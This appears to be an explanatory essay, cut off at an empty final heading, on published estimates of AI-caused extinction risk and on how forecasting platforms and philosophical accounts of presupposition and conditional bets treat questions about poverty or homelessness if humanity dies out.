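# AI extinction risk and the priority of social problems in long-range forecasts

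## What is the question, and how likely do forecasters think extinction is?

Governments, charities and forecasting groups publish estimates of how much poverty, disease or hunger the world will have decades from now. They usually assume that humanity will still exist then. But many AI researchers put the probability of AI causing human extinction, or something close to it, at several per cent, which is high enough to matter for a forecast a century ahead. It may also matter for which problems people should work on, but that is a separate question that depends on further premises.

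A forecast of world poverty in 2122 raises both issues. In 2022 the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users assign probabilities to future events and earn scores for accuracy, opened a tournament on 30 statistics from the website Our World in Data. One question was how many people would live on $10 a day or less (in 2011 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries). *Forecasting Our World in Data* reported that Metaculus' professional forecasters, who come from the most accurate 2% of its users, gave a 44% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be that poor in 2122. The wider public was more pessimistic. In Metaculus' *How many people in the world will live on $10*, the median public forecast fell from 4.67 billion people in 2023 to 1.79 billion in 2122, and the middle half of the 2122 forecast ranged from 557 million to 4.28 billion.

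Neither figure accounts for extinction. Under the tournament's rules, Metaculus would void the question, so that no forecast on it counted, if humanity died out or lost its developed economy first. It treated a population below 5% of the earlier peak as extinct. The rule did not apply to a companion question on world population, where the professionals gave a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million humans would be alive in 2122. In that case, fewer than 500 million people could be poor. If the 16% is roughly the probability of the futures that the rule excludes, the chance of fewer than 500 million poor people across all futures is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.44, or about 53%. The apparent improvement over 44% comes entirely from futures in which almost everybody has died.

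A foundation planning its anti-poverty work might care about either number, depending on whether it wants to predict poverty in a world that survives or across every possible future. It also has to decide what to work on, and neither 44% nor 53% measures how much good its money would do in one place or another.

*Extinction* is the death of all humans. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a lasting loss of control over the future to machines. A *social problem* is a harm that public policy or charity tries to reduce, such as poverty, disease, hunger or homelessness. A *survival-conditional forecast* describes what will happen if humanity survives to the forecast date, as the 44% does, at least approximately. An *unconditional forecast* gives weight to every outcome, including extinction. The *hazard rate* is the probability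 of extinction in a given year if it has not already happened.

### Current estimates

Published estimates of how likely AI is to cause extinction differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating the probability of different events.

Metaculus users give estimates at the low end. In about October 2025, some 1,800 forecasters put the chance at 1% on jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which covers extinction from any cause. The forecast was 2% on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It was also 2% on a related question, whether AI will push the population below 5,000 before 2100. This is twice the figure for extinction from any cause, probably because only 76 people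 had answered, so the two numbers come from different groups, though the event is also slightly broader. The newest figure is higher. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised), whose title uses the informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity, gives a Metaculus mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

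One of the largest surveys of AI researchers' own views is the one that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. It remains the usual benchmark; Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used it in November 2026. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the most general version of the question, the median probability was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The distance between median and mean comes from a minority with very high estimates. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, but thinks the models are plausibly averaging what humans have written.)

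Researchers worried about AI risk may have been more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the methodology that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole group. This is a fairly good reply, but it cannot rule out bias when only 15% of the invited researchers responded. The question's wording is a bigger problem for estimating the risk of extinction. Respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to existential catastrophe, and a researcher who answered 5% may have put most of it on disempowerment. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and described its results as coming soon.

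Well-known individuals disagree even more than the survey respondents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" ranging from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that "doom" in such lists can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to forecast hard questions, launched a three-year panel that offers a more regular source of forecasts. The panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, consists of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-range questions) and members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from mid-2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts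 and superforecasters had raised their expectations.

The panel's risk figures from May and June 2026 are for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, not for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* that the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100. The estimates for AI in 2050 and 2100 are five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so a single number for "the risk from AI" depends on an unstated assumption about how fast AI develops.

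Probability estimates are higher for outcomes less severe than extinction. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, including harms far more ordinary than extinction, each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That 10% is not comparable to the extinction figures.

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry issued a series of public warnings. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that warnings from staff at the AI company Anthropic came within days after similar statements by leaders of its rival OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. One Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years above 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).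 Other specialists then supported the warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", though loss of control is again a broader category than extinction.

These statements are evidence of what some people close to the newest systems believe, but they are personal judgments by people who chose to speak and cannot show what the typical researcher thinks in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles, though he describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

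### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to get forecasters to agree was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 soon enough to be useful, so on the distant questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, sets out the median answers on AI. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe.

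| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts gave extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did, and months of argument did not close the gap. Part of the disagreement was about whether advanced AI would arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 to 1%, more than four times what the same people had given before. The experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. The large difference that remained was over how AI could cause extinction.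 Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. The other side replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, attacks on supply chains or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

It is still unclear which group deserves more trust. The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks, which favours the superforecasters, though Hadshar cautions that superforecasters are a small social circle and may simply know one another's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed equally well overall on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In a smaller project, the institute brought together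 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned side put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%.

### From a total to a yearly rate

Extinction probabilities over ten years and over a century are hard to compare, and a social programme delivers its benefits year by year. It therefore helps to convert each probability into an annual hazard rate.

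Suppose the hazard rate is the same number, h, every year. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. If p is the probability of extinction over the whole period, this must equal 1 − p. Solving for h gives

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 6, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. With p = 1/6 and T = 100, the formula gives h = 1 − (5/6)^0.01, or about 0.18% a year. Ord's number includes disasters that leave survivors, so 0.18% is an upper limit on the yearly extinction risk it implies, although some sources, such as *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite his number as an extinction estimate. The bottom of the Anthropic researcher's range, a 10% chance over ten years, gives h = 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about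 1.05% a year.

| Estimate | Event | Total | Yearly rate | Chance of no such event in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 1 in 6 over 100 years | 0.18% | 91% |
| Researcher in Tom's Hardware | AI kills all humans | 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 59% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% over 78 years | 0.005% | 99.8% |
| Tournament AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% over 78 years | 0.04% | 98% |

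The last column depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. A 10% risk in the coming decade is about 1.05% a year, which would give a 65% chance of extinction within a century if it never changed. Somebody who expects the 10% risk may instead accept the *time of perils* hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the period. Others expect the risk to come later, as the tournament's forecasters do, putting very little of it before 2030 and most of it after 2050. Answers to the general version of the AI Impacts question can't be converted because the question has no end date.

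### What might follow

Even a firm probability of extinction would not settle what to work on. The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one from AI (4% against 2.13%). Yet when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, they gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI work as underfunded at the margin, which is a judgment about existing budgets and has little to do with which disaster is more likely. Forlini (2026), a journalist, made a related complaint about the September warnings in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objecting that the researcher, Jacob Coxon, had not explained what anyone should do.

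People who take the estimates seriously could still leave their social programmes unchanged. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, the risk of extinction from AI would barely change a population forecast whose middle half already spans billions of people. A poverty programme can help only if people survive, so a forecast that assumes survival may be the right one for planning it.

Another response is to move money and effort towards preventing extinction. This is attractive because, as Gowers calculates, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. But the case for it depends on whether somebody knows how to achieve such a reduction, and on how the benefit compares with what the same effort would achieve against disease or hunger.

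A funder could instead stay with social problems and favour programmes that work quickly. If the yearly extinction risk were 1.05% for decades, there would be a 59% chance that anyone would be alive to receive a benefit due in 50 years, compared with 99% for one due next year. At 0.005% a year, the two chances would be almost the same. How much such a risk should reduce the value of later benefits is a question about discounting.

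Forecasters could also publish the poverty figure conditional on survival next to the probability of survival, without any change to budgets. A reader of the 2122 forecast would then see the 44% and the 16% together.

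## How are questions about poverty, health or democracy settled if humanity dies out?

A forecast of poverty in 2100 may or may not account for extinction, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. Whether it does depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules a forecasting platform uses to decide what happened and who was right. Question writers have handled extinction in four main ways, and some long-range forecasts have no stated rule for it.

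### Four possible rules

Suppose a platform asks in 2026 how many people will be poor in 2100, and humanity dies out in 2080. Under *face-value resolution*, the platform follows the literal wording. Nobody is alive, so nobody is poor, and the answer is zero. Under *voiding*, it cancels the question and no forecast counts. Yes/no questions can have a *default of "No"*, where the writer describes what would count as a yes and any other outcome, including extinction, is a no. The platform can also ask about survival in a *separate question*, so that the poverty question only has to describe a world with people in it. The poverty question still needs a rule for extinction, and voiding is the natural choice.

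The result also depends on what the question measures.

| Question | Face value | Voiding | Default of "No", or the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count: how many people live on under $10 a day? | Zero | No forecast counts | The writer has to choose a value, such as "below the range" |
| Rate: how many people per 100,000 die of infectious disease? | No answer (zero divided by zero) | No forecast counts | The writer has to choose a value |
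| Share: what percentage of people live in extreme poverty? | No answer (zero divided by zero) | No forecast counts | The writer has to choose a value |
| Date: when will extreme poverty end? | The date of extinction | No forecast counts | Later than the last date on offer |

Rates and shares are undefined after extinction because the population in the denominator is zero. They also give odd results near extinction. If a disease killed everybody within a year, the death rate would be 100,000 per 100,000 that year, the worst possible figure, and undefined the next. If 5,000 people survived and all of them were extremely poor, the share of people in extreme poverty would be 100%, even though the number had fallen by hundreds of millions.

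Forecasting platforms already have a procedure for questions about when something will happen, and it extends easily to extinction. Metaculus' FAQ gives the example of a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy rocket booster would fly. The booster had not flown by 29 March 2022, the last date on offer, so Metaculus resolved the question as later than that. A question about when humanity will reach a social goal would resolve the same way whether humanity died out first or reached the goal after the last date on offer.

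Small differences in wording can change how a forecasting question is settled if humanity dies out. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money on questions that other users write, *What will happen before 2050* lists the extinction of malaria as a possible event. The market's creator wrote that two straight years without a reported case would count, unless somebody else supplied a definition. Human extinction would meet that test, since nobody would be left to catch malaria or report it. Human extinction alone would not meet a stricter version in the same discussion, which also requires scientists to declare that they expect no recovery of the parasite.

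Manifold's *Global poverty* is about whether world life expectancy will come within five years of the leading large country's by 2050, according to a United Nations body. The answer defaults to "No" if there is no such figure, so extinction would count as a failure to close the gap. If the question were whether the gap would still be more than five years, the same default would make extinction look like success.

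A forecaster who wants a good score should give a different number under each rule. Let s be the probability that humanity survives to the date in question, and p the probability of the outcome if it does. If the platform voids the question on extinction, a forecaster who answers q can expect a score of

s × [p × (score for q if yes) + (1 − p) × (score for q if no)] + (1 − s) × 0.

If the platform voids the question when humanity dies out, the probability of survival, s, multiplies the expected score of every forecast equally, so it doesn't affect which forecast does best. Under any scoring method that rewards honest forecasts, the best answer is then p, the probability of a yes given survival. Under face-value resolution, where extinction counts as a yes, the best answer is s × p + (1 − s). With a default of "No", it is s × p. Someone who thinks survival is 90% likely, and a low poverty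 count 40% likely given survival, should answer 40% if the platform voids, 46% at face value and 36% with a default of "No".

Asking about survival separately supplies the missing s, but it gives forecasters poor incentives. Nobody can collect a payout or a score for correctly forecasting extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should answer 0%, whatever they believe. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous forecaster, makes this complaint about Manifold's extinction markets and compares them to opinion polls. It adds that even people who bet on survival can earn better returns elsewhere than by waiting until 2040. Metaculus' FAQ addresses a related problem. If a question could in practice only resolve "Yes" or be void, Metaculus voids it even when the answer is yes, because otherwise forecasters would learn to lean towards "Yes". A question about total extinction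 has the opposite problem, since people can only ever confirm a "No".

Metaculus can also join two questions into a "conditional pair". Forecasters give one probability for the second question if the first resolves "Yes" and another if it resolves "No", and Metaculus later voids the branch whose condition was not met. If the first question were whether humanity survives, the pair would produce a forecast explicitly conditional on survival. But conditional pairs accept only yes/no questions, so a forecaster could use one for "Will fewer than 500 million people be poor in 2100?" but not to forecast the number of poor people.

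### The Our World in Data tournament

Metaculus had to choose among these rules when it opened the Our World in Data tournament in October 2022, with a grant from the FTX Future Fund. The 30 metrics included child mortality, homicide, deaths from infectious disease, the number of people living in liberal democracies and the number living on $10 a day or less. Forecasters predicted each metric for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus ran a public tournament, with an average of 19 forecasters per question, and a closed one for about 20 professionals. The professionals answered 20 of the 30 questions, with at least ten forecasters on each.

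Nearly all the questions had the same clause on extinction and economic collapse as the poverty question. At the time, Metaculus labelled every void question "Ambiguous". It added a second label, "Annulled", in April 2023. According to its FAQ, "Ambiguous" is now for cases where nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" is for cases where the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed. Extinction would fit "Annulled" better. Forecasts get no score under either label.

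Metaculus's fine print counts humanity as extinct if the population falls below 5% of its previous peak, which would be about 400 million people based on the 2023 population of 8.09 billion. It treats developed society as over once world GDP is below $100 billion, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The second threshold was meant to exclude futures in which many people survive but can no longer keep track of data about themselves.

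That GDP threshold is very low. If a catastrophe left a billion people living on $1 a day, world GDP would still be $365 billion. The poverty question would stand, and every survivor would count as poor. To fall below the threshold, a billion people would have to live on less than 27 cents a day. The clause therefore excludes extinction and near-extinction but keeps most less severe catastrophes. Another provision might still void the question in such a world. If Our World in Data stopped publishing, Metaculus could either find another credible source or resolve the question as "Ambiguous".

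The definition of extinction is also wider than the death of all humans because it limits who counts as human. A person must be similar enough to people of 2022 to have children with them, using only medical help that could have been available in 1900. If most people's descendants had merged with machines or heavily altered their genes, and the remaining ordinary humans fell below 5% of the peak, the question would be void even if nobody had been killed. Metaculus accepts that a future of human minds in machines could be good, and says it excluded such futures for clarity and simplicity.

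Metaculus uses terrorism to explain why it voids these questions if humanity dies out. Our World in Data counted 20,329 deaths from terrorism in 2019, according to Metaculus' *What will be the total number of fatalities from terrorism*. A forecast of zero for 2122 could mean that the forecaster expects either an end to political violence or human extinction. Comments might reveal which the forecaster had in mind, but Metaculus thought they would not remove the ambiguity entirely. Voiding removes it, because a forecast of zero can then refer only to an end to political violence.

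But voiding also excludes some of the worst outcomes that a terrorism forecast might be expected to cover. The professionals were divided about 2122. They considered a "good ending", with dangerous materials and technologies under tight control, about as likely as a "bad ending" in which malicious people could cause unprecedented destruction. If terrorists released a pathogen in 2110 that killed 97% of humanity, the terrorism question for 2122 would be void and the attack would go unrecorded. An attack of the same size during 2122 might count, since the clause applies only to extinction before the listed year.

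The questions on world population and the growth of GDP per person were exceptions. If the population or GDP per person fell below the lowest value that forecasters could enter, Metaculus would resolve the question as below the range instead of voiding it. This was meant to collect estimates of extinction and economic collapse separately from everything else. It works well for population, which can be zero. But GDP per person, like any other rate, is undefined if nobody is alive, and the tournament's summary of the exception does not cover that case.

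Extinction would therefore void the poverty question, where the professionals gave a 44% chance of fewer than 500 million poor people in 2122, but not the population question, where they gave a 16% chance of fewer than 500 million people alive. Other rules for settling the questions also affect what each figure means.

The professional forecasters gave a 44% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be poor in 2122. Forecasters could not enter a value below 500 million, so one who expected 450 million poor people and one who expected none gave the same answer. In their written comments, according to Metaculus, most of the professionals gave at least a 25% chance that poverty would be eliminated everywhere within the century. The public's forecast on Metaculus had a lower quartile of 557 million, which implies less than a 25% chance of a figure under 500 million, compared with the professionals'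 44%.

The 16% is close to a forecast of extinction in the tournament's sense, but not identical to one. Five per cent of the peak population would be 500 million only if the peak were 10 billion. In Metaculus' *What will the world population be in the following years?*, the public's median was 9.54 billion for 2052 and 9.2 billion for 2122, so a peak slightly below 10 billion is plausible and the difference is small. The definition of a human matters more. If the population question used the tournament's standard definition, part of the 16% may represent futures where people's descendants are alive but don't count as human. The 16% is therefore an upper estimate of the chance that nearly everyone will have died.

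No money or ranking depends on the forecasts for 2122. Metaculus offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy on the 2023 questions, $8,000 for accuracy on the 2025 questions and $4,000 for good comments on the later years. It did not plan to score the 2032, 2052 and 2122 forecasts for the tournament, and it expected the poverty and terrorism data for 2023 and 2025 to arrive too late for the prizes. So for the distant years, the voiding clause is mainly an instruction to forecasters about which futures to imagine, and it works only if they read it and keep it in mind.

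At least one forecaster, explaining a forecast about supercomputers, gave some weight to "a technological regression that doesn't cause extinction or complete economic collapse". The professional forecasters' comments on poverty are harder to interpret because some allowed for an unspecified "disaster", and it is unclear from Metaculus' summary whether anyone survives it.

Readers can also miss that a forecast excludes extinction. When Metaculus posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was surprised that the ranges for 2122 were so narrow, since many readers would think a catastrophe or a sudden great improvement likely. Another commenter pointed out that all but two of the questions excluded extinction and extreme collapse, which might partly explain the narrow ranges.

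### The fine print elsewhere

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives, takes a simpler approach. Under a one-sentence rule on the series page, forecasters should assume that AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. The series includes *Five years after AGI, what % of people will be living in extreme poverty?* (2024), where an early median from 27 forecasters was 5%. By October 2026, 35 people had answered and the median was 6.47%, with the middle half of the forecast between 3.19% and 8.26%. In the same listing, the median forecast for infectious disease was 70.7 deaths per 100,000 people a year, from only 14 forecasters. Extinction has its own question in the series, with a forecast of 1%, down from 2% a year earlier.

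Both social questions have to assume that humanity survives, because a share or a rate is undefined without people. The sentence on the series page applies only to extinction caused by AGI, so it does not cover a nuclear war or natural pandemic that kills everyone in the same five years. It also sets no threshold like the tournament's 5%, so forecasters have to guess whether a world with a million survivors counts as extinction.

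Someone can leave extinction out of a question and still consider it likely. The Metaculus staff member who announced the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* put the probability of doom at around 60%, but wrote that the future could still go in very different directions if humanity avoids extinction, and that people should plan for those futures now. The 6.47% would apply to a minority of possible futures for somebody who accepts that 60% estimate, and to almost all of them for somebody who accepts the 1% forecast.

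A few Manifold markets explicitly resolve "N/A" if humanity dies out. In *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders bet on explanations for survival, and the market resolves "N/A" if humanity is extinct or "effectively extinct", a phrase its creator left undefined. At one point the prices were 42% for a stall in AI progress, 30% for a benign superintelligence, 15% for an international moratorium and 13% for anything else. These prices add up to 100% because they exclude extinction, so they don't measure how likely survival is. The 30% also covers worse outcomes than a reader would probably expect, since the creator later clarified that "benign superintelligence" would be the answer even if the superintelligence had killed many people, as long as the species survived.

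The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is best known for its extinction forecasts, but it also included ordinary social questions. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results. About 70.6% of the world's population lived under autocracy in 2022, and the median forecast for 2100 was 65.5% among superforecasters and 55% among experts. The superforecasters expected 87% of Americans to call themselves very or fairly happy in 2100, and the experts expected 85%. In discussing these medians, Williams does not say whether they assume that humanity survives. They almost have to, since both figures are shares of a population and would be undefined if nobody were alive, but the forecasters had also spent months thinking about how humanity might end.

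The choice of rule would change the answer to another of the tournament's questions. Both groups estimated a roughly 6% chance that, by 2100, world production of the main crops will fall by at least 70% within three years. If everybody died, farming would stop, so the answer, taken at face value, would be yes. Voiding the question would remove those futures from the 6%. Most forecasters expected nuclear war to be the cause, but some also named AI and biological disasters, so the scenarios they considered do overlap with extinction.

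Forecasters who thought an event would never happen still needed a way to say so when the tournament asked for a year. One question asked when at least half of American adults would first expect to have no children, or no more children, because they were worried about the long-term future. Many participants thought this would never happen. The superforecasters' median was the year 2700, although they also put about a 5% chance on human extinction before 2250. The experts' median was 2400, but the upper end of their 90% range was the year 10^210 (a one followed by 210 zeros), far beyond the year 4,750,000, the upper end of their range for human extinction. The most likely explanation is that experts who wanted to answer "never" typed an enormous number instead.

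Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, asked them 22 long-range questions about climate change for a project linked to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Extinction was a question of its own, with dates of 2100 and 2300. Good Judgment's summary gives no rule for settling the other questions if humanity dies out. Extinction would hardly matter for some of them, because they would have an answer even if nobody were alive. For example, the median forecast was that nearly 30% of the present Amazon biome would turn into savannah by 2100, which could happen with or without people, whereas crop yields depend on farmers.

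The extinction figure from that project doesn't give the probability of human survival either. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100, even if not a sufficient one. Subtracting that from 100% would ignore every extinction scenario in which climate change played no essential part, including most of those that worry AI researchers.

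If a question has no extinction clause, a platform's general policies may not settle how it resolves. In its FAQ, Metaculus commits to following the written text of a question whenever possible, which suggests that a question about the number of poor people would resolve to zero. But Metaculus can also void a question when events overturn an assumption that the writer never stated, such as the assumption that a data source will keep publishing, and extinction would overturn many such assumptions. Metaculus advises writers to specify in advance what should happen if an assumption fails, but acknowledges that they don't always manage to.

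Expert surveys usually have no resolution criteria, because nobody plans to check the answers. In 2026 Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts how people and institutions could become more resilient as AI spreads. One respondent, whose answer the centre published as *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), objected that the questions seemed "premised on the continued existence of humans". The respondent expected AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in about five years and thought extinction a serious possibility. The survey had no separate question about survival, so the respondent had to raise the risk in an answer about resilience.

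## Does extinction solve a social problem, or make the question meaningless?

If humanity dies out in 2080, whether homelessness has ended by 2100 is partly a question of logic. A forecaster can settle the logical question without having a view on the ethical question of whether that would be any kind of improvement.

### Face value and presupposition

The argument for taking the question at face value is that homelessness ends when nobody is homeless, and if nobody exists, nobody is homeless. In logical terms, the claim "there is no x such that x is a person and x is homeless" is true of a world without people.

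But the same logic also makes "everybody is homeless" true in an empty world. Logicians usually read that sentence as "there is no person who has a home", which holds when there are no people. Anyone who treats the literal truth of "nobody is homeless" as good news therefore has to explain why the truth of "everybody is homeless" is not bad news.

The argument for voiding goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's paper "On Referring" (1950), which attacked Bertrand Russell's account of sentences like "the king of France is bald", when France has no king. Russell thought the sentence was false because it asserts, in part, that there is a king. Strawson thought a speaker takes the king's existence for granted, so without a king the statement is neither true nor false. Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, explains the difference in terms of entailment and presupposition. A sentence that entails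 something false is itself false, while one that only presupposes something false has no truth value.

On Strawson's view, the king-of-France sentence is still meaningful because somebody could have used it to say something true when France had a king. Used today, it is neither true nor false. By the same reasoning, a question about homelessness in 2100 would still be meaningful if humans were extinct by then, but it would have no answer.

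This argument applies only if the sentence presupposes that there are people. Linguists test for presuppositions by negating a sentence or turning it into a question and checking what a listener would still infer. "Not everybody has a home" suggests that there are people just as strongly as "everybody has a home" does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) includes "every" and "all" among the words that work this way. The verb "end" presupposes an earlier state, much like "stop" in the encyclopedia's example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. "Homelessness has ended" presupposes that homelessness once existed, which would still be true after extinction. The case for voiding is therefore stronger for "everybody has a home" than for "homelessness has ended".

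Strawson partly retreated in 1964. He noticed that people readily call "the exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" false, because the sentence is about the exhibition, not the king. He concluded that a failed presupposition matters only if it concerns the topic. For homelessness, the verdict therefore depends on what the forecaster was asked. "Homelessness has ended" sounds true as an answer to "Which problems of 2026 still exist in 2100?", which is about a list of problems, but wrong as an answer to "How are people living in 2100?", which is about people.

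Russell thought the dispute over the word "false" was "purely a verbal question". Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, agrees that Russell's theory does not depend on that use of the word, but thinks the two men must also have disagreed about something more substantial. Russell's other reply matters more for forecasts. He complained that Strawson's argument relied on the word "present" in "the present king of France", and would fail if "in 1905" replaced it. Cohen sides with Russell here. A sentence containing "now" or "this" can fail because of when or where somebody uses it, but a sentence with a fixed date should not depend on context in that way. Forecasting questions nearly always name a year, so Strawson's theory is a weak basis for voiding all of them.

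Shares have a separate problem, because a share of zero people is 0/0, which is undefined. The share just before extinction can't be used instead, because it depends on who survives longest. If 2% of people are homeless and the homeless and housed populations shrink at the same rate, the share will stay near 2% almost to the end, but it will reach 100% if the last survivors all sleep in the open.

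Read literally, a homelessness rate therefore doesn't become 0% after extinction, even for someone who prefers Russell's analysis to Strawson's. On Russell's analysis, "the homelessness rate in 2100 is 0%" asserts that there is such a rate. After extinction there would be none, so the sentence would be false, and so would "the homelessness rate in 2100 is above 0%". Only the number of homeless people would be zero.

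### De Finetti's called-off bet

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti offered a more practical reason for voiding. In a paper presented in 1935 and published in 1936, he gave statements of the form "if A, then C" three possible values. The statement is true if A and C both happen, false if A happens without C, and null if A does not happen. In the same three cases, someone who bets on C on condition that A happens wins, loses or gets the stake back.

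De Finetti had the idea by September 1928, earlier than most scholars thought. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) describes a manuscript from that month about someone who bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and then never throws it. In formal logic, "if I throw it, it will show heads" is then true, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. But nobody would pay out on the bet. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, de Finetti used the example of a bet on a football match that is cancelled if the match is a draw. Someone who says extinction proved a forecast of "no homelessness" right is like the bettor who claims his winnings without throwing the coin.

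Ordinary speakers seem to share this intuition. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) discusses a 2013 experiment by Baratgin, Over and Politzer in which participants judged conditional sentences "true", "false" or "neither". Their answers fitted de Finetti's scheme better than rival three-valued schemes. However, the sentences in such an experiment contain an explicit "if", which most questions about poverty or homelessness lack.

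The fair price of a called-off bet is a conditional probability. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) describes de Finetti's bet as a ticket whose seller refunds the price if the condition fails. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if humanity survives to 2100 and nobody is homeless, pays nothing if humanity survives and somebody is homeless, and is refunded if humanity dies out. A buyer thinks there is an 18% chance of survival without homelessness, a 72% chance of survival with it and a 10% chance of extinction. If the price is x dollars, the buyer gains 100 − x in the first case, loses x in the second and breaks even in the third. The ticket is fair when

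0.18 × (100 − x) = 0.72 × x,

which gives x = 20. That is the same as 0.18 ÷ 0.90, the probability that homelessness has ended given that humanity survives.

De Finetti also argued that any other price would be irrational. Suppose the buyer keeps the same probabilities but pays $30 for the ticket. The seller can then buy two tickets from the buyer at prices the buyer considers fair: one for $18 that pays $100 if humanity survives without homelessness, and one for $3 that pays $30 if humanity dies out. Whatever happens in 2100, the payments on the three tickets cancel out, so the seller, who received $30 and spent $21, keeps $9. At a price of $20, this method earns the seller nothing.

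A face-value bet would also pay $100 on extinction, raising its chance of paying out to 28%. It would still be worth only about $20 to a self-interested buyer, because nobody could collect after extinction.

A voided question can therefore have a sensible forecast with a precise meaning, but de Finetti's scheme doesn't determine which condition to attach. Bookmakers can offer football bets with or without a refund for a draw. Question writers have the same freedom and should choose based on what they want to learn.

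### Three hard cases

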